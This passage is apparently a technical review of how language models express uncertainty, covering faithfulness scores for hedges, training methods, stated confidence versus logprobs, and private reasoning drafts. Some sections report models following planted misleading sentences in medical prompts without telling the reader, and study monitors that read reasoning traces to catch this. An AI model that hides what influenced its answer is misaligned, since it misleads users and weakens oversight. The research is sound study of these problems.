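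Suppose a model learned 100 drug doses from an old handbook, and 40 of them have since changed. When someone asks about one of these drugs, the model gives the handbook's dose, no matter how many times they repeat the question.

| What the model writes for every drug | Calibrated? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| "The dose is certainly…" | No, only 60% are correct | Yes, its answers never vary |
| "There is a 60% chance that the dose is…" | Yes | No, it always gives the same dose |

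A calibrated statement of confidence matches how often the model's answers are correct, while a faithful hedge matches the model's own uncertainty. For a patient asking about a drug dose, the calibrated statement is more useful, but the model can't learn to make it until someone has checked its doses. Anyone can test whether a hedge is faithful, even without knowing the right answer, by asking the question again and seeing whether the answer changes.

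Calibrated statements of confidence can also leave out useful information. If a model's internal confidence is high for some answers and low for others, and it is right 60% of the time overall, it can write "60% sure" every time and be calibrated. A faithful model would express less confidence in the answers that are guesses. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *MetaFaith* that methods for matching stated confidence to accuracy can make hedges less faithful.

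### Scoring a hedge

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a score for faithfulness. They split an answer into assertions and give each one two numbers. Decisiveness, *D*, is the probability that a reader would give the assertion, judging only by its wording. Confidence, *C*, is the share of 20 further sampled answers that don't contradict it. Another language model judges the wording and the contradictions. For *n* assertions, the score is

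$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|D_i - C_i|$$

In the sotorasib example, suppose 12 of the 20 samples name the correct target, G12C, six name G12D, and two name G12V. Suppose also that readers take "probably" to mean 70%.

| Answer | *D* | *C* | *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It targets G12C." | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "It probably targets G12C." | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| "It targets G12D." | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
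| "There is a 30% chance that it targets G12D." | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The last answer names the wrong protein but gets a perfect score, because the score measures only whether the wording fits the model's uncertainty. Needless hedging lowers the score as much as missing hedging does.

Counting contradictions treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as agreement, which avoids the trouble semantic entropy had with them. But averaging across assertions lets easy claims hide a badly hedged one. For example, "Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets G12D" would score 0.65 if every sample agreed that it is a cancer drug, even though the doubtful claim about G12D is as badly hedged as before.

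A plain average of faithfulness over many answers would give a high score to a model that is nearly always sure and always sounds sure. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers by confidence into ten bands and weight each band equally, a measure they call conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that states everything as fact scores about 0.5, because its decisiveness *D* is always 1, so its faithfulness *F* equals its confidence *C*, which averages one half across the bands.

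The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models, all now superseded, on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt asked them to express uncertainty, the best scores were 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4, but decisiveness was still only weakly correlated with confidence.

### What a constant "probably" would score

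*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* puts current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) also describes 0.5 as the score of a model whose decisiveness is independent of its confidence. That is true of a model that always sounds certain, but not of every such model. If a model gives every assertion the same decisiveness *d*, and its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its cMFG is

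$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

This score is 0.50 for a model that always expresses certainty (*d* = 1), 0.71 for one that always says "probably" (*d* = 0.7) and 0.75 for one that always gives even odds (*d* = 0.5). Always saying "probably" would therefore slightly beat the best result of 2024. A score below 0.75 is weak evidence that a model's hedges follow its uncertainty at all, unless the correlation between hedges and uncertainty is also known.

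Judging decisiveness is another weak point. Yona and colleagues found that their judge's scores broadly matched a survey of how people read probability words. But when Liu and colleagues compared the same scoring method with human ratings of hedges, the correlation was only 0.21. Liu and colleagues' own version reached 0.67, so even the improved scores are a rough guide to how decisive a sentence sounds to people.

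### Teaching models to hedge

The easiest approach is to improve the prompt. In MetaFaith, one model writes an instruction for another to reflect on its confidence and express it in the answer. The operator adds the instruction to the system prompt, so the method needs no access to the model's parameters. Across 14 models, it improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hedge its answers according to its confidence. For each question, they sampled ten answers and estimated the model's confidence in each from how many of the others contradicted it. They then matched that confidence to a hedge, using a table based on research into how people understand such words. For example, the table gives "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 and "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90. They used a second model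 to work the hedge into the answer, then trained the original model on its own hedged answers.

The method raised cMFG from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79 in three open models, while simply asking for hedges gave 0.55 to 0.59. Two of the three trained models scored above the 0.75 that a constant hedge could reach. The method also lowered the largest model's accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the questions.

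Some of the resulting sentences are strange. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, a trained model answered that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. A name that the model rates as probably wrong is little help to someone who wants the right one. The table also assigns "impossible" to any confidence of 0.1 or less. If a model gives ten conflicting answers, the procedure labels all ten impossible, even if one of them is correct. "I don't know" would describe that situation better.

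In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, the training target is a number after each sentence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) rewarded small open models when these numbers were close to the agreement among sampled answers. The model also had to predict how well it had done. If *p* is the share of its numbers that it expects to be faithful and *g* is the actual share, the researchers calculate

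$$Z = 1 - (p - g)^2$$

When an answer is more faithful than average, they multiply its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + *Z*, so training favours answers whose quality the model judged accurately. A different model then rewrites the numbers as hedges suited to the audience. The table gives average scores over ten sets of questions.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 |
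| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Training on hedged answers (Eikema and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Rewards without self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Rewards with self-prediction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| The same, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With MetaFaith prompts, the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. The trained models kept their accuracy, whereas the MetaFaith prompt lowered the two small models' accuracy by three and four percentage points.

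These scores come from a revised measure, so they aren't comparable with those of 2024. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the revised measure covers only the range of confidence a model uses. This can raise the score of a constant hedge. For example, if a model's confidence runs evenly from 0.4 to 1, always expressing 0.7 would score 0.85. Better evidence comes from one set of questions on which the trained models' stated confidence stayed close to their sampled confidence at both low and high levels, which would be impossible with a fixed phrase. Hedges can therefore reflect part of the decoding state, but apparently only after training for that purpose.

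A system can also add hedges after the model has answered. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does this, and acknowledges that the result can be no better than the confidence signal it starts from. Its most robust signal requires repeated sampling for every question. Training moves most of that computation to the development stage. Eikema and colleagues needed about 15 hours to generate the data and 2.5 hours to train a model on one graphics processor.

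### What stated confidence predicts

Many developers ask for a number instead of a hedge and treat "90%" as the chance that the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tests this interpretation by comparing reported confidence with logprobs as predictors of whether the answer was right and whether the model would later keep it.

The model first answered a question. In a separate request that included this answer, it rated the chance that the answer was correct, either with one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or with a number from 0 to 100. In another request, it chose between giving the answer to a fictitious user and saying "I don't know". The earlier requests did not mention this choice.

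Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered multiple-choice versions of two tests without reasoning first. The tests were SimpleQA (short factual questions) and MMLU-Pro (harder questions, here in science and technical subjects). For the logprob measure, Kumaran took the probability of the chosen option and rescaled it with a temperature fitted on separate questions to improve calibration.

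The score for correctness measures how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, as in the tests of semantic entropy, and guessing again scores 0.5. Kumaran calculated the same kind of score for the later decision, and subtracted one from the other:

$$\Delta = \text{score for the decision} - \text{score for correctness}$$

| Signal | Score for correctness | Gap (Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
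| Stated label | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Stated number | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 |

Logprobs separated right answers from wrong ones better than either kind of stated confidence did, and they predicted the decision about as well as they predicted correctness. Stated confidence predicted the decision considerably better than it predicted correctness, with an average gap of 0.16 across the study's eight models. Removing a warning to be careful from the decision prompt didn't change the pattern.

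Stated confidence can predict whether a model will withhold an answer more accurately than it predicts whether the answer is correct, and still be an estimate of correctness. For example, suppose a model honestly but imperfectly estimates the chance that each answer is correct, and withholds every answer it rates below 60%. Its ratings would predict perfectly which answers it withholds, but only imperfectly which ones are correct.

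Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated label that the logprob could predict and tested what remained. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median score of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In the reverse test, what remained of the logprob predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate readiness to commit.

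That conclusion goes a little too far. If the model bases its decision on its own estimate of whether the answer is correct, errors in that estimate will affect the decision too. The remainder could consist of such errors, which would predict the decision but be unrelated to accuracy. The test can't easily distinguish a separate readiness to commit from a mistaken belief that the answer is right. Either way, someone using the number as a reliability score would be relying on a measure whose variation is largely unrelated to accuracy.

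Kumaran also applied a simple classifier to Gemma 4's internal activations. Using activations from just after the answer, the classifier scored 0.94 at predicting whether the model would later stand by that answer, but only 0.66 at predicting whether the answer was correct. Using activations from the end of the question, before the options and the answer, it scored 0.68 and 0.53. So the disposition to stand by an answer forms largely after the model answers, but before anyone asks about it.

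To test whether stated confidence affects the decision to answer, Kumaran isolated a pattern of activation linked to stated confidence and removed the part it shared with logprobs. Pushing Gemma 4 towards the low-confidence end of this pattern made it withhold more answers. This supports a link between stated confidence and the decision, but the evidence comes from one model. In Gemma 3, the patterns for stated confidence and logprobs overlapped too much for the test to be useful.

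The result for reasoning models is less favourable to logprobs. In four such models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Think, stated confidence again predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 tests. But it also predicted correctness better than logprobs did in four of the seven tests where both were available. Logprobs miss most of the doubt that the reasoning has already settled, so stated confidence, though flawed, may be the best low-compute signal for these models.

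### Using a stated number as a reliability score

A company that automatically accepts answers with a stated confidence above 90% may find that its threshold rejects almost nothing. On the MMLU-Pro questions, Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, although all four non-reasoning models got fewer than half the questions right. Adjusting the stated numbers to match past results can correct their level, so that "100" becomes "45%", but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones when nearly all have the same number.

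Asking a model to rate its confidence and then asking whether it would withdraw its answer gives less protection than two independent checks would, because the two replies are closely linked. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), an earlier study of four models, likewise found that stated confidence helped predict when a model would abstain, although it was worse than calibrated logprobs at identifying correct answers.

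When token probabilities are available and the model answers without reasoning, they are a better place to start than stated confidence. GPT-4o's token probabilities improved the stock-trading filter, but its stated score did not. For a reasoning model, a company should compare stated confidence with repeated sampling on its own past cases.

Hedges in words are even harder for software to use. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme argue that the meaning of these hedges is subjective and that it is unclear how a later program should treat a claim marked "possibly". A program can easily read a confidence value from a separate numerical field, but that value still needs a clear meaning.

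### Warnings beside a wrong answer

A model can also express doubt by pointing out a problem with the question. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, studied this as part of conversational repair, which is how speakers deal with misunderstandings and other trouble. They gave five models 2,600 arithmetic problems that have no valid answer. In one, Faye arranges her crayons in 16 rows of −6 crayons, and the model has to work out the total.

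Every model answered more than half of these questions wrongly, usually with a number. The researchers counted how many of the wrong answers at least warned of a problem. The last column is the share of answers that were wrong multiplied by the share of those with no warning.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with a warning | Wrong and unmarked, as share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
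| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58% | 69.7% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 60.4% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 82% | 53.3% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 47.4% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 42.2% | 32% |

DeepSeek gave warnings on a larger share of its errors than Phi-4 did, but it made so many more errors that more of them went unmarked. DeepSeek would rank higher if the models were compared on warning rate alone.

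The warning rates are approximate because Lachenmaier and colleagues counted warnings with a simple classifier, trained on 100 answers, that was right 75% of the time. They use it only to identify general trends. If its error rate was the same for answers with and without warnings, the true rates would run from about 34% for Phi-4 to 89% for Claude. They also didn't count warnings on solvable problems, so a model that warned about every problem would have scored very well.

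The output format was a further problem because the researchers had asked for the final answer in a marked box that a program could easily extract. A program that reads only the box would receive a number for Faye's crayons and discard any warning in the text around it.

A user who doubts an answer can ask "Are you sure?", but the response may depend more on the model than on the answer. On solvable problems, GPT-4o kept over 99% of its correct answers after such challenges, but also more than 70% of its wrong ones. DeepSeek kept only 57% of its correct answers after "Are you sure?". When researchers suggested 36 as the answer to impossible problems, Claude gave 36 in 1,127 cases. Whether a model keeps or changes its answer when questioned is therefore poor evidence of whether that answer was right.

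### Whether readers take notice

Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues, which suggests that expressing uncertainty in ordinary language can reduce people's over-reliance on a model when they look for facts. Whether this improves accuracy depends on which answers are hedged, because hedging a correct answer also reduces reliance but doesn't help the reader.

A common objection to hedging is that if every answer begins with "I'm not sure, but", people will learn to ignore the phrase, and they would be right to ignore it. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers are correct, and that it hedges 90% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Hedged and unhedged answers are then both correct 80% of the time, so the hedge gives the reader no reason to treat them differently.

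Suppose instead that a model with a 20% error rate hedges 70% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. About 64% of the hedged answers are then wrong, compared with about 8% of the others, so a reader who ignored the hedges would miss a valuable warning. The objection is therefore strong against a fixed disclaimer but much weaker against hedges that vary with the risk of error.

It is unclear how quickly readers learn the difference. Participants in the medical experiment on uncertainty displays saw only eight answers each, too few to learn much about how a model uses its warnings. People who have spent months with a model that hedges constantly may also keep ignoring hedges when they switch to a better one.

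Less frequent hedging is also risky, because readers may assume that unhedged claims are safe, as some programmers did with unhighlighted code. Readers would get no warning about the handbook model's 40 outdated doses, no matter how faithful its hedges were.

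## Private reasoning and the moment of commitment

When a model writes "It probably targets G12C", it has to choose the hedge before it names the target. In ordinary generation, the model uses each token to compute the ones that follow, and the user sees that same token and may already have acted on it. A person can work out a sum on scrap paper before announcing the result, but a model generating text this way can only write its working where the reader sees it.

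Reasoning models write a draft, often called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and the operator decides how much of it users see. The draft lets the model change course before it commits to an answer. It also moves most of the evidence of doubt into text that users may not be able to see.

### What a public token rules out

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Think, When to Speak*, call the text that a system has output so far the committed transcript, $\Gamma_t$. In ordinary generation, the model's next state *h* depends only on the prompt *x* and this transcript, and each new token *y* joins the end of it:

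$$h_{t+1} = f(x, \Gamma_t), \qquad \Gamma_{t+1} = \Gamma_t \oplus y_{t+1}$$

They argue that a longer transcript leaves fewer continuations open. Once an answer begins "Fever is not", it can no longer begin "Fever is a common symptom". The model can still write "Actually, that's wrong", since softmax sampling leaves every token some probability, but such reversals are usually improbable and don't remove the opening. Some answers to the Harvard riddle contradicted their opening, which stayed at the top of the answer.

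A private draft splits the transcript in two. The private context Σ contains everything the model has written, and Γ contains only what the user sees. At each step the model either thinks or speaks:

| Action | Private context Σ | Public transcript Γ |
|---|---|---|
| Think | Gains the new token | Stays the same |
| Speak | Gains the new token | Gains the new token |

A model without private reasoning shows the reader every token it writes. A typical reasoning model finishes its private reasoning and then writes its whole answer, so the reader can wait a long time for the answer to begin. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, the small model Qwen3-4B wrote about 17,000 tokens on average before starting its answer.

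### Training a model to choose when to speak

Wei and colleagues wanted a model to release parts of its answer during the draft, but only parts that the draft already supported. Simply rewarding early output would encourage filler such as "Great question". They took about 330,000 problems with reasoning and answers written by a larger model, keeping only those with correct results, and split both texts into blocks at the blank lines. After each block of reasoning, a checker looked for the longest opening stretch of the answer that followed from the reasoning so far. If *R* is the reasoning and *A* the answer, the number of answer blocks released after reasoning block *k* is

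$$\ell_k = \max\left(\ell_{k-1},\ \max\{m : R_{1:k} \text{ supports } A_{1:m}\}\right)$$

Suppose the answer has three paragraphs and the checker returns 0, 1, 0 and 3 after four successive blocks of reasoning. The rule turns this into 0, 1, 1 and 3, so the first paragraph appears after the second block and the other two appear after the fourth. The outer maximum prevents text from being withdrawn when the checker briefly returns too low a number, but it also means that a paragraph the checker wrongly approves stays approved.

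The model first learned to imitate these interleaved texts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct final answers. The paper's formal objective penalizes late disclosure, but the reward in the main experiments does not.

| Model and training | Maths accuracy | Tokens between visible updates (maths) | Science accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 66.3% | 17,339 | 55.9% |
| Think, then answer | 73.8% | 21,316 | 19.0% |
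| Interleaved, imitation only | 38.3% | 4,035 | 13.8% |
| Interleaved, after rewards | 80.0% | 8,519 | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 74.0% | 16,942 | 64.0% |
| Think, then answer | 80.6% | 16,709 | 51.4% |
| Interleaved, imitation only | 50.8% | 3,522 | 23.1% |
| Interleaved, after rewards | 79.2% | 13,829 | 57.1% |

The "think, then answer" rows show the final results of conventional training. Compared with those models, interleaving cut the average wait by 60% in the small model and 17% in the larger one. Imitation alone gave much shorter waits but much worse answers. As the rewards restored accuracy, the waits grew again, and the larger model's average visible token came only about 4% earlier than in the conventional model.

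The small model's six-point lead in mathematics is hard to attribute to interleaving, because the interleaved model had 120 extra steps of reinforcement learning. Both kinds of training also hurt performance on other tasks. The original models did better on the science questions and scored 67% and 72% on programming problems, compared with 40% and 55% for the interleaved versions.

The experiments measured waiting in tokens and involved no users. Wei and colleagues also left for later work the important question of how often the trained model releases text that its reasoning does not support. The checker vetted the training examples, but nothing comparable vets the model's output in use. The self-checks that models often write after reaching an answer pose a related danger. The training texts keep these checks, but by then the user has the whole answer, and the method relies on later text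 not contradicting it. Training on examples with only correct answers would give the model little practice at retracting a wrong one.

### Reading a preference before the verdict

Holding text back lets a model revise its answer before showing it, which is useful only if the answer is not yet fixed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, tried to measure when the answer becomes fixed. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct four numbers and asked whether the sum was even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of "yes" or "no".

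At every token before the verdict, they calculated how likely the model would be to write each possible verdict at that point, and took the difference of the logarithms:

$$\delta_t = \log p(\text{yes} \mid \text{text so far}) - \log p(\text{no} \mid \text{text so far})$$

When δ is 2, "yes" has about 88% of the two verdicts' combined probability. Zhang and colleagues dated commitment to the earliest token from which δ always favoured the eventual verdict, provided that δ was at least 2 in magnitude at that token. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the verdict.

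| Task | Average lead | Average lead in a stricter repeat | Accuracy of a simple live rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 17.4 | 3.5 | 52% |
| Same task, reworded prompt | 19.7 | 4.7 | 52% |
| Same task, "affirmative" or "negative" | 17.2 | 4.2 | 51% |
| Is *a* + *b* greater than *c* + *d*? | 31.1 | 13.7 | 95% |

The stricter repeat used templates that the scoring software could always read. On the even-sum tasks, its leads were only three to five tokens, roughly the distance from the word "even" or "odd" in the line above to the verdict. The model may therefore have settled on "yes" only when it wrote "even", which in effect gives the answer.

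The comparison task is better evidence of an early preference. In the main run, the preference had settled about five tokens in, probably before the model had finished its first sum, and the verdict began around the 37th token. The model got ten of these 64 questions wrong, and in eight of those it had settled on the wrong verdict before stating it. So δ, like stated confidence, predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right.

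The analysis so far uses the model's output probabilities. To find the same preference in the internal activations, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear formula that estimates δ from the activations in one middle layer. On the even-sum tasks, the estimates correlated with the true values at 0.93 to 0.96. But when the formula was fitted to the other formats and applied to the reworded prompt, the correlation was only 0.44. A method of reading activations that works on one prompt can therefore fail on a paraphrase.

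The high correlations could also be misleading, because activations record how far the model has got through the template and δ tends to grow in size towards the verdict. A formula that seems to detect a preference might therefore mostly detect position. To check this, the researchers trained a network to compress the activations into two sets of eight numbers, one for preference and one for position. The preference set predicted δ with correlations of 0.79 to 0.94, compared with 0.40 to 0.72 for the position set. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, this difference largely disappeared. The activations thus seem to contain a preference that position alone can't account for, although the two are far from cleanly separated.

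Position also matters when using the signal live, for example to stop a draft once the answer is settled. The simple live rule in the table stops when δ has an absolute value of at least 2 and has kept the same sign for three tokens. On the even-sum tasks, it stopped almost immediately and did no better than chance, because δ went on to change sign two to seven times in an average answer. Tuned rules predicted 89% to 100% of the verdicts in small held-out sets, but they all waited until the model was between 35% and 75% of the way through the template. Ordinary chat answers have no template against which to measure that progress.

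### Right answers that lose at the last step

Activations might also contain a correct answer that the model fails to give. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for such cases in eight models with one to eight billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions, such as where somebody was born. When a model favoured the wrong first token, the researchers checked whether its middle layers still ranked the right token above up to eight decoys, taken from the answers to other questions of the same kind.

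They used three methods to read the layers. The logit lens applies the model's own final step to an unfinished state, skipping the remaining layers. The tuned lens corrects the state first, because unfinished states differ systematically from final ones. The third method is a small network trained to tell right answers from decoys. As a control, they trained an identical network with a random candidate marked as right.

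| Method | Share of failures in which the right token beat every decoy |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23% to 42% |
| Tuned lens | 33% to 43% |
| Trained network | 27% to 31% |
| Control network | 10% to 15% |
| All three real methods agree | 10% to 16% |

The control did about as well as picking one of nine candidates at random, so the trained network was detecting a real signal. However, the three methods often picked out different questions, so whether a model "had" the right answer internally depends a good deal on the method used to look for it.

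The right token loses when its final score is lower than its strongest rival's, which makes the margin $M = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{rival}}$ negative. Ruscio and Thompson strengthened the part of the final state that favours the right token until it reached the level typical of the model's correct answers. This put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, while random changes of the same size almost never did. But the full answer was right in only 31% to 38%. A correct first token can still lead to the wrong name, as in "Adam Levine" for Adam Smith.

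Developers can't use this method in a product to show the answer a model "really" knew, because both the edit and the test against decoys require someone to supply the right answer first. When failures with and without a readable right answer were paired by initial margin, the edit repaired those with a readable answer less often in all eight models, though the difference was clear in only five.

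In one experiment, 18 to 45 questions per model got the right answer with one prompt format but not with another. Copying an internal state from the successful run into the failing one restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the state came from a different question. A model can therefore answer wrongly because of the prompt's format, so it is worth rephrasing an important question before accepting the answer.

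The code for an earlier version of the study applied one processing step twice. For one model, the resulting distorted state reproduced the model's own top token in only 16% of checks. The corrected version withdraws the conclusion that models fall into two types. Researchers should confirm that their extracted state reproduces what the model would have written before they trust such readings.

### Showing readers the draft

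The draft consists of words, so it is easier to read than activations, and showing it might help people judge the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with 125 participants in five equal groups. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an argument in physics, chemistry or mathematics but would struggle to solve problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

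One group saw only the answer. Others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards to support the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. The third column below is derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 47.3% |
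| Full trace | 76.0% | 55% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 43.6% |
| Explanation in favour | 75.0% | 58% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and explanations persuade people without informing them, and that they increase "false trust", their term for the last column. Their figures only weakly support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which they attribute to the participants' limited knowledge. The full trace raised acceptance of wrong answers by about two points and acceptance of right answers by 15. The summary did not raise acceptance of wrong answers. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so even the 11-point difference between the one-sided explanation and the two-sided arguments could be due to chance.

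The safer conclusion is that the trace made people more willing to accept answers and gave them little help in catching errors. As with the shaded words in the medical experiment, the effect on accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If 90% of the answers had been right and participants had behaved the same way, the trace group would have judged 73% correctly, the two-sided group 66% and the answer-only group 59%, all below the 90% that someone would have scored by accepting every answer.

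The two-sided arguments are the most promising format in the table. They matched the full trace in overall accuracy, at 60.4%, and were the only addition that lowered acceptance of wrong answers by more than about a point. They present a kind of alternative by giving the reader a reason to consider a different answer. Participants rated the traces and summaries least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although only these texts came from the process itself.

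### Cues that the answer doesn't mention

A reader may also need the draft to learn what influenced the answer. Medical systems often give a model outside material, such as notes from a patient's record, and a mistaken diagnosis can pass from one note to the next until it looks like established history. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) imitated this by adding one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. The sentence either gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option or asserted without evidence that the option was correct.

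They tested two open models that expose their full reasoning, R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which does not. Another model then judged whether each reasoning trace and each answer mentioned the added sentence. Its judgments agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 100 questions.

| Model | Misleading sentence | Chose the wrong option it supported | Answer didn't mention it | Chose the option without mentioning it |
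|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | Evidence | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| R1-14B | Assertion | 73% | 73% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Evidence | 43% | 54% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Assertion | 62% | 93% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | Evidence | 21% | 52% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Assertion | 49% | 87% | 53% |

The last two columns come from 1,153 questions in which the misleading sentence named no source, and the final column is the product of two reported rates. The final column can exceed the overall rate at which models followed the misleading sentence because the full set includes sentences attributed to patients, which the models mostly discounted. Adding a misleading sentence attributed to an authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often, compared with 4 points for one attributed to a patient.

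The unattributed assertion was the more effective of the two, and the models mentioned it less. When the prompt contained one, more than half of GPT-5.4's answers chose the asserted option without telling the reader about the assertion. A junior doctor might also defer to a senior colleague who says the answer is C, but should tell the patient's other doctors why.

The evidence rows look better partly because the study counts an answer as mentioning fabricated evidence if it states or paraphrases the claim. A model that repeats the false finding as fact therefore counts as disclosing it, even if the answer gives the reader no reason to doubt it, though the reader at least has a specific claim to check.

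The traces were much more open than the answers, failing to mention the misleading sentence in only 2% to 19% of cases. But a sentence can influence a trace that never mentions it. For 40 such traces from R1-14B, Linzmayer and Elhadad cut the reasoning off at successive points, attached each opening portion to the original question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish the answer 30 times. Any shift towards the wrong option then had to come from the reasoning. In the typical trace, the wrong option reached a probability of one half about 35% of the way through when the misleading sentence gave fabricated evidence, and 72% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The later rise may only reflect when the model usually settles on an answer, since the researchers had no comparable traces from questions without a misleading sentence.

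They also tested whether a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, could detect the affected answers. This monitor read either the trace or the answer and estimated how likely it was that something other than clinical evidence had influenced the decision. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of undisturbed answers. With a description of the warning signs in its prompt, it caught 78% of the affected gpt-oss-120b decisions from the trace and 23% from the answer. For R1-14B the figures were 41% and 32%. The description came from the same data as the test, so the rates would probably be lower on new cases. Without the description, the monitor caught 46% from the gpt-oss-120b trace.

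### The case for private drafts and the case for disclosure

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people shouldn't treat traces as explanations. In one of their studies, they trained small models to find paths through mazes. A model trained on traces from different mazes produced solutions at least as accurate as one trained on the right traces. In another study, DeepSeek R1's long traces were the most useful for training other models and the least comprehensible to people. They conclude that developers should let models write whatever produces the best answers, even if it isn't language, and that people should decide whether to trust an answer by checking the answer itself.

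The maze results show that a trace can help a model without making sense, but they come from models far simpler than a chatbot. The position paper also claims that summaries make people more likely to accept wrong answers. It relies on an experiment by Palod and colleagues, from the same research group, but the experiment's figures don't support the claim. Checking the answer itself is also often impossible. A program may be able to verify a mathematical proof, but not the patient's diagnosis in a retrieved note.

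The medical study suggests a better reason to keep drafts readable, which is that a trace can hold useful evidence even if it isn't a faithful account of the computation. If it contains the line "the note states that the answer is C", a monitor can act on that, whether or not the surrounding argument describes how the model decided. A draft of meaningless symbols would remove this evidence, and users have few substitutes for it because the best reasoning models no longer return logprobs.

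Still, this doesn't mean that every user should see the raw draft. It can run to many pages, it contains ideas the model later rejected, and a reader may take its length as a sign of care. A competitor could also train its own model on it, as with logprobs. The argument for disclosure is strongest for hospitals, auditors and others who run software over thousands of answers, and much weaker for a person who reads one answer.

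Current products mostly keep the draft private. Kambhampati and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cite proprietary concerns for hiding their models' actual reasoning, although customers pay for the hidden tokens. Users see what appears to be a summary. DeepSeek R1 shows the full text, and anyone who runs gpt-oss-120b can read its trace. Summaries might keep or drop the mention of a misleading note, and the medical study didn't test them. Providers can still read the hidden reasoning. Linzmayer and Elhadad report that OpenAI's containment plan of August 2026 depends on monitors that read the reasoning of its next frontier model and interrupt dangerous activity.

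A provider could offer its customers the same service by running a monitor over the hidden draft and sending a label with the answer. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 answers are corrupted, and that the monitor performs as well as it did on the gpt-oss-120b traces. It would flag 78 of the 100 corrupted answers and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so about six in seven warnings would be false alarms. The label would therefore be more useful if it quoted the sentence in the patient's notes on which the answer seems to rest, rather than declaring the answer corrupted, because the doctor could check that sentence. The trace will often contain it.

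## Removing or blurring doubtful claims

Besides warning the reader, a system can delete a doubtful claim from its draft or replace it with a vaguer one that is more likely to be true.

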